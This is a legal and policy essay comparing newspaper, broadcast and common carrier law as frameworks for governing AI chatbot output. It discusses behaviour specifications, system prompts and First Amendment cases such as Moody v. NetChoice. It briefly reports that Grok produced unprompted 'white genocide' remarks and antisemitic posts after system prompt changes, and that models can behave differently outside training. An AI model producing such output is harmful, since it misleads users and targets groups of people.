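# Lessons from broadcasting and common carrier law for governing what AI models say

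## How companies set what a model says, and how US law treats newspapers, broadcasters and carriers

People ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok about politics as well as recipes and tax forms. The answers depend heavily on decisions the companies made beforehand. Some companies write down some of these decisions in a behaviour specification, a document that sets out how a model should answer and what it should refuse. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for Claude.

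US law has set different rules for different kinds of private companies that carry political information to the public. A newspaper may print one side of a question and ignore the other, but a radio station could not air only one side between 1949 and 1987. A telephone company has no say in what its customers tell each other. How these precedents apply to an AI company depends largely on which of these businesses, if any, it resembles.

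### How an answer takes shape

A developer first trains the model underneath a chatbot to predict text, running an enormous body of writing through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at guessing the next word. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF* (2026) describes the result as a representation of statistical patterns in language, not of the truth. The three advocacy groups (EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation) were opposing a policy on AI accuracy that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had proposed that month, but this part of their argument is standard. One engineer they cite says that a model at this stage often doesn't stop when it should and "will blabber on forever".

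Post-training turns the predictor into something that answers questions. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce more like them. Anthropic also uses what it calls character training, which rewards the model for responses that reflect a chosen set of values and traits, according to the company's 2026 update on its election safeguards. Someone has to pick the raters, write their instructions and choose the traits. David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, whom the advocacy groups quote, argue that even a representative panel of raters would pass on the norms of its own society and time.

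The behaviour specification records the goal of this work. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". It states the behaviour the company wants but leaves out most of how to achieve it, and the model does not look it up before each reply. OpenAI's staff train and test models against it. Its main readers are employees, users, developers and policymakers, whereas Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) primarily for Claude itself. Anthropic treats that text as the final authority, with which its other guidance and training should agree.

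Neither company claims its models live up to the document. OpenAI aims to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and gives several reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind a revision, or may accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec. No training process covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A specification is therefore good evidence of what a company intends, but weaker evidence of how its models will behave for users.

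The system prompt applies only when someone uses the model. It is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and users usually can't see it. The company that made the model can write one, and so can any business that builds a service on it. Changing a system prompt takes minutes and doesn't require retraining the model.

Instructions to a model come from many sources and will sometimes conflict, so OpenAI ranks them in what it calls a chain of command. Hard rules come first. Neither users nor developers can override them, and most prohibit things like helping to build weapons. A larger set of defaults ranks below them. The model may drop defaults on tone and style if the context suggests it, but it drops those on truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed to. OpenAI reasons that a user who wants a different factual stance should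 have to say so, which keeps the change in the open.

### What the companies have written about political questions

OpenAI issued the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side on contested questions when asked but should otherwise approach them objectively. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts line by line and found that the chain of command and the "red-line principles", a short list of the company's public commitments, were basically unchanged.

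One of those commitments, which bears directly on politics, is OpenAI's promise never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to "intentionally compromise objectivity". Unlike most of the Spec, this promise is about the company's own conduct. It does not cover the system prompts of other businesses that build on OpenAI's models, or define objectivity in a way that would settle a hard case. OpenAI has been fairly candid about that kind of vagueness. In August 2025 it said that readers could interpret one line from the Spec, "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", in many different ways.

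Anthropic trains Claude to give different political viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", a principle it traces to Claude's constitution. It wants Claude's answers to help people reach their own conclusions without steering them. The company drew attention to this "political even-handedness" in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

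The two standards overlap a lot and differ mainly in form. Mowshowitz reads the Model Spec as principles and rules of action and the constitution as an account of character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. An outsider can check a transcript against a rule such as "take a side only when asked" more easily than against a description of character. But OpenAI, too, now leaves more to the model. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

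xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began in May 2025 to publish something else, the system prompts themselves. It started posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub after an unauthorised change had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In July 2025 the posted prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. A published prompt gives the public the exact words that the model receives, which is more than a specification offers. It contains nothing about which answers the company rewarded in post-training.

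### One question, layer by layer

Suppose a user in Ohio types "Should abortion be legal?" and nothing else. The model has learned the arguments, court cases and vocabulary of the dispute from its training text, in whatever proportions they appeared there. Some countries and some kinds of people write far more of the internet than others, so the mix is skewed before anyone at the company has thought about abortion.

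Post-training then shapes the form of the reply. The model will tend to set out the main positions or give a straight verdict, depending on which kind of answer raters preferred.

The rule in OpenAI's behaviour specification lets the model take a side when asked, but leaves unclear whether this user has asked. "Should" might be a request for an opinion or for help thinking the question through. In practice, the model's habits from post-training will determine which way it takes the question. If the user had written "make the best case for a ban", the instruction would have been explicit and would have overridden the default of objectivity.

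The system prompt can also change the answer. A Catholic diocese and an abortion-rights group could each build a service on the same model and instruct it to answer from their own point of view. OpenAI's defaults allow both, since developers may steer a model's viewpoint within its safety limits. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI's red-line commitment bars the company from deliberately slanting answers through the system prompt.

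Now suppose the company sincerely wants to be neutral. It still has to choose between "fetus" and "unborn child". It has to decide whether the question has two sides or the five or six positions that people actually hold, from a ban at conception, through limits at various weeks, to no limit. The answer can describe the law of Ohio or skip the law and go to the ethics. It can include health statistics or opinion polls, or leave them out, and something has to come first. Refusing to answer doesn't get the company out of this, because it must then decide which questions are contested enough to refuse. (Abortion, presumably. Vaccine mandates? Votes for women?)

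Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation seem right to conclude that no stage of building a model is purely factual, and that there is no "unaltered" version to which a regulator could tell a company to return. Differences between companies' models also suggest that the companies make real choices. When Anthropic ran models from several developers through scenarios that set one value against another, Claude models leaned towards "ethical responsibility" and OpenAI's towards "efficiency and resource optimization". Some answers are still more slanted than others. By almost any definition of balance, a reply that gives one side of the abortion debate four paragraphs and the other a sentence is less balanced than one that gives two paragraphs to each side.

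### Three legal models

The older media raised the same issue of who picks the words, and American courts and legislators gave a different answer for each.

| | Newspaper | Broadcaster | Common carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the content | The editors | The station, under a public licence | The customer |
| Main duties | None to give balance or print a reply | Serve the public interest; offer rival candidates equal opportunities; from 1949 to 1987, follow the fairness doctrine | Serve all comers on reasonable and equal terms |
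| Who is liable for unlawful content | The paper, along with the author | The station, except for what candidates say in airtime it must give them | As a rule, the customer alone |
| What justified the treatment | Government may not take over the editor's job | Frequencies are scarce, so a licensee holds one in trust for the public | The business offers itself to everyone, and customers often have no alternative |

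The fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views on them. It reflected what lawyers call the public trustee model, in which a broadcaster gets a scarce licence and owes its audience something in return. In 1969 the Supreme Court relied on scarcity when it upheld the doctrine and a rule that gave people attacked on air a chance to reply. Five years later it struck down a similar rule for newspapers, a Florida law that made them print replies from candidates they had criticised. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, treats that case as an early instance of the Court protecting an information provider's expressive choices.

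Common carriers have less control over what they transmit than newspapers or broadcasters do. A telephone company, for example, must connect a call whatever the caller's politics. Congress regulated telephone companies and broadcasters in the same statute, the Communications Act of 1934, but specified that a broadcaster is not a common carrier.

A company's liability for speech mostly depends on whether it chose what was said. A newspaper can be held liable for what it prints because it selects the content, while a telephone company generally isn't liable for what its callers say because it has no such role. Broadcasters are similarly exempt when the law requires them to give a candidate airtime, since they cannot censor what the candidate says. AI companies are harder to place because no person composes a chatbot's answers, whereas a person composed each message in the older media. The user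 writes only the question, but the company has done a great deal to determine what kind of answer the chatbot will give.

### What the First Amendment restricts

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press, but it does not bind private companies. In the words of a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, it "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". A user has no First Amendment claim against Anthropic if Claude declines to write a campaign speech, but Anthropic may well have one against a federal agency that orders it to change how Claude discusses abortion. Even without a law or order, officials' threats or requests can violate the amendment when they amount to coercion. Brown notes that some philosophers think people also have a moral right against private censorship, because the largest platforms hold something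 like the power of law over their users' speech. US constitutional law has not adopted this view.

Listeners have their own First Amendment rights. A court weighing an order against an AI company would have to consider the public's interest in receiving the model's answers as well as the company's interest in shaping them.

The First Amendment also restricts compelled speech, in which the government forces a private party to express or carry a message. A law requiring every chatbot to present both sides of the abortion debate would immediately raise this issue, at least if the chatbot's answers count as the company's speech. The issue hardly arises when a telephone company is required to connect every caller, because nobody assumes that callers express the company's views.

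Whether a court upholds a law that restricts protected speech depends largely on which test the court applies. Strict scrutiny, the harder test to pass, applies to most laws that single out speech for its content. The government must show a compelling interest and a law drawn narrowly to serve it, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message. The government then needs only an important interest, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. In 1997 the Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny to uphold, by five votes to four, a statute that required cable companies to carry local television stations. For broadcasters, the Court has allowed even some rules about content under a test closer to intermediate scrutiny, which is how a balance duty (any legal duty to present political views evenly)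 could be upheld for radio but struck down for newspapers.

Such a duty would probably count as a rule about content if applied to a chatbot, since an official would have to read the answer to know whether it was balanced. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation make this argument against the Federal Trade Commission's proposed accuracy standard. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what kind of thing a behaviour specification is, and there are four views on this.

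One view is that the specification is an editorial policy, so the company is as free as a newspaper to be one-sided. A second view is that conversational AI is infrastructure, so the specification would be something like a carrier's terms of service, and the company would have a duty to serve everyone on equal terms. A third is that the dominant AI companies are like the old broadcasters and therefore owe the public balance. A fourth view, not shown in the table, is that the specification is a product design, like a car's, so a bad answer is a defect to be handled under consumer-protection and liability law.

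## The case that a behaviour specification is an editorial policy

People who regard a behaviour specification as an editorial policy think that AI companies work much as newspaper publishers do. A publisher decides what the newspaper is for but never reads most of the copy before it goes to print. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare a company that wants its model to give reliable answers with a publisher who founds a newspaper to get reliable reporting. The publisher hires reporters and sets up procedures, while the AI company picks training texts and corrects the model with human feedback. The three scholars see no reason for the law to treat the two differently.

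Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI + 1A* (2026) that the selection of training data, the aims of post-training and the guardrails are editorial choices, "no less expressive than those of a newspaper editor or parade ...". One of Barthold's examples is Google's image generator, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. The public blamed Google, and Google changed the system. Barthold reasons that nobody would have cared if the pictures hadn't reflected Google's own decisions. The episode does show that Google controlled the output, but control isn't quite the same as expression, since a car maker controls how its brakes work without the brakes being speech.

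If the editorial view is right, a company could openly write a specification that favoured one party, and the government could not order it to add the other side, just as it could not order a newspaper to. The argument depends on a line of U.S. Supreme Court cases about who may decide what goes into a publication, a parade or a feed. The most important for AI is *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a dispute about social media. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, was among the many organisations that filed briefs supporting the platforms.

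### From a newspaper to a parade

*Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) concerned Florida's right-of-reply law for newspapers. Defenders of the law argued that many towns now had only one newspaper and that a few owners had too much power over opinion. The Supreme Court expressed some sympathy with that argument but struck the law down. It held that editors decide what goes into a paper and how to treat public issues, fairly or unfairly, and that Florida could not make those decisions for them. The Court also thought that editors who had to give up space for replies might cover campaigns less.

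*Tornillo* is the precedent that most helps an AI company with a large market share. If a local newspaper's monopoly could not justify a duty to publish the opposing view, a chatbot's popularity probably couldn't either, provided its answers count as the company's speech.

In 1986 the Court extended the rule to a company outside the press. California had ordered a gas and electric utility to include a consumer group's material in the billing envelopes that carried the utility's own newsletter. The Court held that the state could not make the utility carry views it disagreed with, even to give customers a wider range of views.

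In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade let in almost anyone but turned away a gay and lesbian group that wanted to march with a message of pride. Massachusetts tried to make them admit the group, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the organisers. It held that they had First Amendment rights even though the parade had no single clear theme and they were lenient with other groups. A general-purpose chatbot has no single theme either. It writes wedding toasts and explains tariffs, and its developer intervenes firmly in only a small share of requests.

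Barthold's other precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that the basic principles of the First Amendment do not vary when a new medium appears, and that games, like books and films, communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue. Barthold argues that language models do this too. The comparison deals well with the objection that chatbots are new and interactive, but it is less helpful on authorship, because people at the game studio wrote the dialogue.

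The Supreme Court has rejected some challenges of this kind. In 1980 it let California require a shopping mall to admit people handing out leaflets, and in 2006 it let Congress require law schools to admit military recruiters. The mall owner didn't claim to be expressing anything, and a law school isn't speaking when it hosts job interviews. In *Moody*, the Court concluded from these cases that an order to carry someone else's views raises a First Amendment problem if, and only if, it would alter the carrier's own expression. An AI company's case would therefore depend largely on whether the chatbot's answers are the company's own expression.

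### The Florida and Texas laws

Politicians in Florida and Texas believed the largest social media companies were suppressing conservative opinions, so in 2021 both states passed laws to stop them.

| | Florida (SB 7072) | Texas (HB 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms covered | Over $100 million in yearly revenue, or over 100 million monthly users | Over 50 million monthly users |
| Limits on moderation | No banning candidates; no demoting posts by or about them; no acting against news outlets over content; consistent use of the platform's own standards | No removing, demoting, demonetising or otherwise disfavouring posts because of their viewpoint |
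| Duties of explanation | Publish standards; give a "thorough rationale" within seven days for removing or altering a post | Give reasons for removing a post; answer appeals within 14 days |
| Appeals court ruling, 2022 | Eleventh Circuit kept most of the law on hold | Fifth Circuit let the law stand |

According to ITPro's *Judge blocks Florida's social media law*, the law set fines of up to $250,000 a day for platforms that banned a candidate, but exempted platforms whose owners also owned a theme park.

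Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sued in both states. The Eleventh Circuit thought that a platform which removes or demotes a post is exercising editorial discretion, a speaker's protected choice of what to include, leave out and emphasise. The Fifth Circuit thought that moderation was "not speech" at all. It added that even if it were, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas. (The lead opinion also drew on common carrier law, as people who regard conversational AI as infrastructure do.)

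In July 2024 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to set both rulings aside because nobody had worked out everything the laws applied to, a problem that had little to do with editing. The associations had attacked each law as a whole, which lawyers call a facial challenge. To win, they had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. It was unclear, for example, whether the laws governed how Gmail filters mail or how Etsy displays customer reviews. The Court sent both cases back for the lower courts to find out.

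Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion went further because she wanted to keep the Fifth Circuit from repeating its mistakes. Facebook and YouTube remove, rank and label posts under written standards on matters such as hate speech and misinformation. Kagan treated this as the same kind of activity as editing a newspaper or choosing who marches in a parade. Texas wanted to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms, but she held that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A state could pursue variety in other ways, such as enforcing competition law.

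Kagan did not need to decide whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applied, because she thought Texas's law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, the easier test. A law requiring balanced chatbots, passed to correct political slant, would have the same weakness if chatbots' answers are speech. Barthold concedes that this part of *Moody* was not strictly necessary to the result, but a majority of the justices joined it, and they wrote it to guide the lower courts.

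### What the courts have done since

The Florida case went back to Judge Robert Hinkle, who had first blocked the law in 2021. The state now argued that the First Amendment did not apply because algorithms choose what each user sees, mostly from viewing habits. Hinkle rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (18 June 2026). People write the standards and set up the algorithms that apply them, and the standards keep a great deal off the platforms. Hinkle noted that *Moody* protected feeds because editorial judgments were "influencing" them, which is less than fully determining them. The First Amendment therefore covers "mixed curation" by people and algorithms. The degree of automation can still matter at the next stage, when a judge decides whether the state's reasons are good enough.

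Even so, the associations did not win outright. They were still asking for a ruling that went well beyond particular companies, and the parties still disputed facts about the law's full reach, so Hinkle sent the case towards trial. Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026* reports that the judge had already set a date of 8 September. Both sides have continued to observe the parts of the original injunction that the Eleventh Circuit approved.

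California's SB 976 restricts the personalised feeds that platforms may show to minors without a parent's consent, but does not regulate their content standards. The Ninth Circuit mostly declined to block it. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) wrote that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, and probably isn't expressive if it merely gives people the content they appear to want.

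Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, with evidence about how their own feeds work. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila in San Jose denied their requests for preliminary injunctions. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies said that their feeds carried a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that the companies had left a blank in that sentence, which the algorithm filled in from each user's history. If YouTube shows someone cat videos, for example, the clips reflect that person's history rather than the company's opinion of cats. YouTube's staff did choose the goal of keeping users satisfied, but Davila did not think that choice was expressive either.

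Davila viewed the platforms' written rules quite differently. When people at a company themselves decide that they don't want nudity or hate speech on the site, the First Amendment protects that decision.

The ruling has annoyed free-speech advocates. Mike Masnick complained in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) that judges keep treating a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in *Moody* as though she had answered it. The complaint has some merit, though Davila also relied on evidence from the companies' own engineers about how their systems work. The order is only preliminary. Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the law while the companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

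The two judges disagree about feeds that mix written standards with personalisation. Hinkle treats the whole compilation as covered by the First Amendment once the standards play a significant role. Davila separates the steps and protects only the moderation. Almost every chatbot answer mixes the developer's standards with the user's wishes, so it matters a good deal to AI companies which approach prevails.

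### Composing text instead of sorting posts

*Moody* was about what Facebook and YouTube do with other people's posts. A chatbot's answer has no outside author, and it isn't obvious whether that strengthens or weakens the case for treating a behaviour specification as an editorial policy.

The lack of a third-party author may strengthen the company's case. Kagan wrote that selecting and presenting content is speech whether or not the content comes from third parties. Readers attribute a Facebook post to the person who wrote it, but they can attribute Claude's answer only to Anthropic. If sorting other people's words is expression, then producing a text to one's own standards should be too.

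But the editor of a compilation works with messages that people wrote, whereas no one at the AI company has written the chatbot's answer, and usually no one there has seen it. Volokh and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to defend the company's claim to be the speaker, especially for answers its staff could not have predicted. Some scholars go further and say that nobody means anything by a model's output, which is part of the case for treating that output as a product's behaviour.

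This distance between staff and output isn't entirely new. YouTube receives more than 500 hours of video a minute, so its employees can't have watched most of what their rules remove or demote. Algorithms apply the rules, but the Supreme Court still saw editorial choices in that moderation. Chatbots are new in that the algorithm also supplies the words.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson would rather avoid the problem by relying on the rights of users. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision rested on the readers' rights, regardless of the foreign sender's. Volokh and colleagues conclude that a state could not ban AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion, even if no one with rights of their own is speaking.

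That seems a strong argument against bans, but it is weaker against a balance duty, which would add opinions to an answer without necessarily removing any. Some users might welcome that, and the Court appealed to the public's right to receive ideas when it upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969. Listeners' claims can also fail if they have another way to get the material. Davila rejected a claim on behalf of minors partly because they could still search for any video they wanted. Barthold replies to the point about balance that the state may not decide what the right mix of viewpoints is, but the authority for this is *Moody*, which protected speakers. An AI company resisting a balance duty would therefore still need to show that the answers are its own speech.

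### When the model gives users what they want

In a footnote to *Moody*, Kagan set aside feeds that respond "solely to how users act online". She contrasted them with Facebook's and YouTube's standards, which contain many "user-agnostic judgments" about what deserves promotion. Chatbots do some of both. A user who asks for the best case for banning abortion has filled in most of Davila's blank, and the company can hardly present the resulting essay as its own position. But asking only "Should abortion be legal?" expresses no preference, so if the model sets out several positions at equal length, that is largely because the company decided it should.

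Post-training divides in a similar way. A company that trained its model only towards answers users rated highly would look a lot like the platforms that lost in San Jose, since its staff would have chosen a goal and let users' reactions determine the content. A company that tells its raters to reward equal treatment of the two parties has made the kind of judgment Kagan had in mind. Most companies probably do both, and a court might have to work out which produced a given answer.

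Barrett joined Kagan's opinion in full, but in a concurrence she asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform relies on a large language model to determine which posts are hateful and should be removed. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result in *Moody*, quoted a remark that even the people who build such systems don't really understand the decisions those systems make. A federal judge in Florida has since drawn on Barrett's question when doubting that a companion chatbot's words were protected speech. The Ninth Circuit panel in California was more cautious, and Nelson called AI "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own".

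Barthold thinks Barrett asked the wrong question. Barthold would have judges ask only whether the end product is expressive, so long as "some human choice exists somewhere along the chain", and not inspect how that choice was made. Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. An editor might run an article on a gut feeling, as a favour to a friend, or after flipping a coin.

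The point about editors is the best of these. Courts have never asked newspapers to prove that they thought hard enough, and it would be alarming if they did. The comparison with Pollock is less convincing, because a painter can look at the canvas before deciding to show it. "Somewhere along the chain" is also very broad. Engineers chose to optimise the San Jose feeds for engagement, and somebody chose how every spam filter and thermostat would work. Barthold requires the end product to be expressive, which excludes the thermostat, but doesn't explain whose expression a chatbot's answer is.

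### What a written specification adds

The judges disagree on much, but they all give weight to written standards. Kagan and Hinkle both relied on Facebook's and YouTube's published rules in their accounts of editing. Davila ruled against the platforms but still described their standards as value-laden judgments by human beings. A behaviour specification is the closest thing an AI company has to those documents, so writing one should strengthen the company's claim to editorial discretion. Volokh and colleagues made a related point in 2023, when their examples of people carefully crafting a model's speech included Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles.

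Some parts of a specification support this case better than others. Anthropic's rule of political even-handedness is plainly a decision about how to treat public issues, which *Tornillo* left to editors. An instruction to be useful is closer to the general goals that did not impress Davila, and an instruction to use good judgment is close to Barrett's example of leaving the decision to an AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now leave a lot to the model's judgment, which may weaken their legal position. They could reply that a publisher also trusts its reporters' judgment, but reporters have First Amendment rights of their own, so it matters less how much of an article was the publisher's idea. Because a model has no such rights, the companies' First Amendment claim has to rest entirely on the people who work there.

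A promise of objectivity shouldn't cost a company its protection. A newspaper that tries to be fair to both candidates is still editing, and *Hurley* does not require a speaker to have a narrow message. The company could presumably drop the promise and take sides, as a newspaper could. (Whether it may keep advertising neutrality while taking sides is a matter for consumer-protection law.)

Some answers inevitably depart from the specification, and these are harder to count as editorial judgment. Hinkle asked only that standards have a significant role in the result, which most AI companies could probably show for their answers on politics. But a company will find it awkward to defend an answer as its editorial judgment after publicly disowning it, as xAI disowned Grok's "white genocide" replies. It would be strange to call such an answer editorial policy, though a court might protect it anyway,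 since a newspaper's misprints are part of the newspaper.

The protection would also cover only some of what a model does. The Supreme Court noted in *Moody* that a business can engage in expression in one of its functions and not in another. A law school, for example, engages in expression when it teaches but not when it lends a room to recruiters. Likewise, the same model may explain immigration policy and book flights, and a rule about how it books flights would not obviously interfere with anyone's editorial discretion.

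Liability tends to come with editorial choice, so a company that claims a chatbot's answers as its own speech to defeat a duty of balance will find it harder to deny responsibility when an answer defames someone.

### What a government could still require

Some regulation would survive even if courts fully accepted the editorial view. Barthold would let states regulate AI companies' data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, and *Moody* leaves competition law in place.

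The law on disclosure is less certain. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit thought that Florida could probably make platforms publish their standards and announce changes to them. But it rejected a requirement to explain every removal, because the largest platforms make millions of such decisions a day and the burden would discourage them from moderating at all. The Supreme Court later set that ruling aside, so it is no longer binding, but it suggests how judges might treat similar rules for AI. A law requiring companies to publish their behaviour specifications would have a fair chance of surviving a challenge, and a much better one than a law requiring a reasoned explanation for every refusal.

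A legislature might instead try to hold a company to its own document. Florida did this when it required platforms to apply their standards consistently, but Judge Hinkle thought the provision was probably too vague, at least for some platforms. He wrote that "consistency is often in the eye of the beholder" and that a platform should not face severe penalties because a jury later found two of its decisions inconsistent. Consistency is even harder to judge in a chatbot, which can word its answer differently each time someone asks the same question.

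Hinkle also doubted Florida's rule against ranking posts by or about candidates. As written, it banned placing such a post either above or below other content, but every post in a feed appears above or below others. A law forbidding chatbots to put one side's arguments ahead of the other's would have the same problem, because an answer that presents both has to start with one of them.

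## The case that conversational AI is infrastructure with a duty to serve

Supporters of treating AI as infrastructure point to how much customers depend on it. Thousands of businesses sell products that run on models they rent from a few companies, and many people now take their questions to a chatbot first. A start-up that loses access to its model may have to close, while a reader turned away by a newspaper suffers little harm. American law has often dealt with this kind of dependence by making the supplier a common carrier.

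If an AI company were a carrier, its behaviour specification would resemble a railway's conditions of travel. The comparison depends on what, if anything, a chatbot carries.

### What a carrier owes and what it gets in return

A common carrier must serve anyone who asks and can pay. Its rates must be just and reasonable, and it may not favour some customers over others without good cause. It delivers what the customer hands over without changing it. US communications law adds duties, such as letting other carriers connect to the network, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Wireless Internet Serv. Providers Ass'n v. FCC* (2025).

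A duty to treat customers equally can sometimes allow a carrier to offer them different terms. *Uncommon Carriage* (Reid, 2024) describes how regulators and courts decide whether a telephone company has discriminated unlawfully. They ask whether two customers bought similar services, whether the company gave them different terms, and whether it had a reasonable justification. Telephone companies have successfully defended customised packages under this test, and courts have let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approve separate rates for the press.

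In return, carriers usually face little liability for what they transmit. In 1940 a federal appeals court held that telegraph companies had a duty to send even defamatory telegrams. Other courts disagreed and held companies liable if they knew what they were sending. Many carriers also received privileges from the government, such as a local monopoly or the power to take private land.

### Who counts as a carrier

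Judges and scholars have used several tests to decide which businesses owe these duties. The most influential comes from two 1976 cases that the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC) brought in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal regulators. Under the NARUC test, a carrier offers its service to everyone alike, and its customers send messages "of their own design and choosing".

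In *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers*, Bhagwat (2025) thinks the part of the definition about customers' messages is essential. Without it, Walmart would be a common carrier, because it serves anyone who walks in.

| Test | Main difficulty | Result for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The business holds itself out to serve everyone | A company can escape by choosing its customers | Almost anyone can open an account, but companies announce that their models will refuse some requests |
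| The business has market power | Standard Oil's monopoly did not make it a carrier, while city inns with many rivals had to serve all comers | Depends on how easily customers can switch |
| The business is important to the public | Almost any large business qualifies | Probably yes, but the same goes for supermarkets |
| Customers send messages of their own choosing | Courts must decide how much processing is too much | True of the user's question, but not of the answer |

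Reid points out that the "holding out" test is circular. A company that turns some customers away is not offering its service to everyone, so it is not a carrier and has no duty to stop turning customers away.

Legislatures can avoid the problem by naming an industry in a statute, as Congress did with railroads in 1887 and with telegraph and telephone companies in 1910. Most carriers have acquired their duties this way since the late nineteenth century, and AI companies probably would too.

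### Telegraphs, news agencies and telephones

New York's telegraph law of 1848 required companies to send telegrams in the order they received them, but newspapers could arrange to have news of general interest sent ahead of its turn. Forty years later Congress passed a broader rule that required "equal facilities to all".

News depended heavily on telegraph lines. By the 1870s Western Union carried most American telegrams, and it gave the Associated Press favourable terms. Newspapers outside the agency complained that they couldn't compete. In 1900 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the Associated Press itself had a duty to serve newspapers without discrimination. The agency reorganised in New York to escape the ruling, which Missouri's highest court soon declined to follow.

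The Illinois case is a closer parallel to AI than the telegraph is, because a news agency writes what it sells. The court ruled on whom the agency had to serve but left the wording of the reports to its editors.

Telephone law later protected people who wanted to build on the network as well as callers. AT&T tried to ban the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that others in the room couldn't overhear. The FCC sided with AT&T, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the decision in 1956. In 1968 the FCC itself struck down AT&T's ban on the Carterfone, an early wireless device that connected to a landline.

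Telephone companies have rarely claimed a First Amendment right to choose which calls to connect. Reid attributes this to the claim being too weak to be worth making.

### Net neutrality and the edited internet service

Internet providers have fought common carrier status much harder. In 2015 the FCC classified them as common carriers and adopted net neutrality rules, which barred them from blocking lawful websites, slowing them down, or taking payment to speed some up. The rules applied to companies offering access to "all or substantially all" of the internet, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them in 2016.

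The providers asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the rules violated their editorial discretion. The court refused in 2017. Judge Sri Srinivasan explained that a provider could still edit, because the rules did not cover a company that made clear to customers that it was selling a filtered service, such as one limited to family-friendly websites. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, wrote in dissent that this made compliance optional and reduced the duty to a "simple prohibition against false advertising".

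Srinivasan's exception mattered little for internet providers, because none had shown any real interest in selling an edited internet. It would matter a great deal for AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents explaining that they shape their models' answers, and few users expect anything else. On Srinivasan's reasoning, such a document could count as the notice that exempts a company from the duty, and a carrier-style rule would then bind only a company that advertised an unedited model.

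The FCC dropped its net neutrality rules in 2018 and restored them in 2024. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set them aside for good unless Congress acts. The court relied on two definitions in the communications statute. A telecommunications service transmits information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". An information service offers a capability for "generating", "transforming" or "retrieving" information, among other things, and the FCC may not treat a company as a common carrier for providing one. The court classified internet access as an information service because it lets customers acquire, store and use data.

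If an internet provider is not a carrier under this statute, a chatbot's developer can't be one either, because a chatbot plainly generates information. However, the ruling does not prevent legislatures from passing new laws, and California's 2018 net neutrality law still applies, as *Loper Bright Delivers Another Death Blow to Net Neutrality* (Cambridge) notes.

### The attempt to extend the duty to platforms and search

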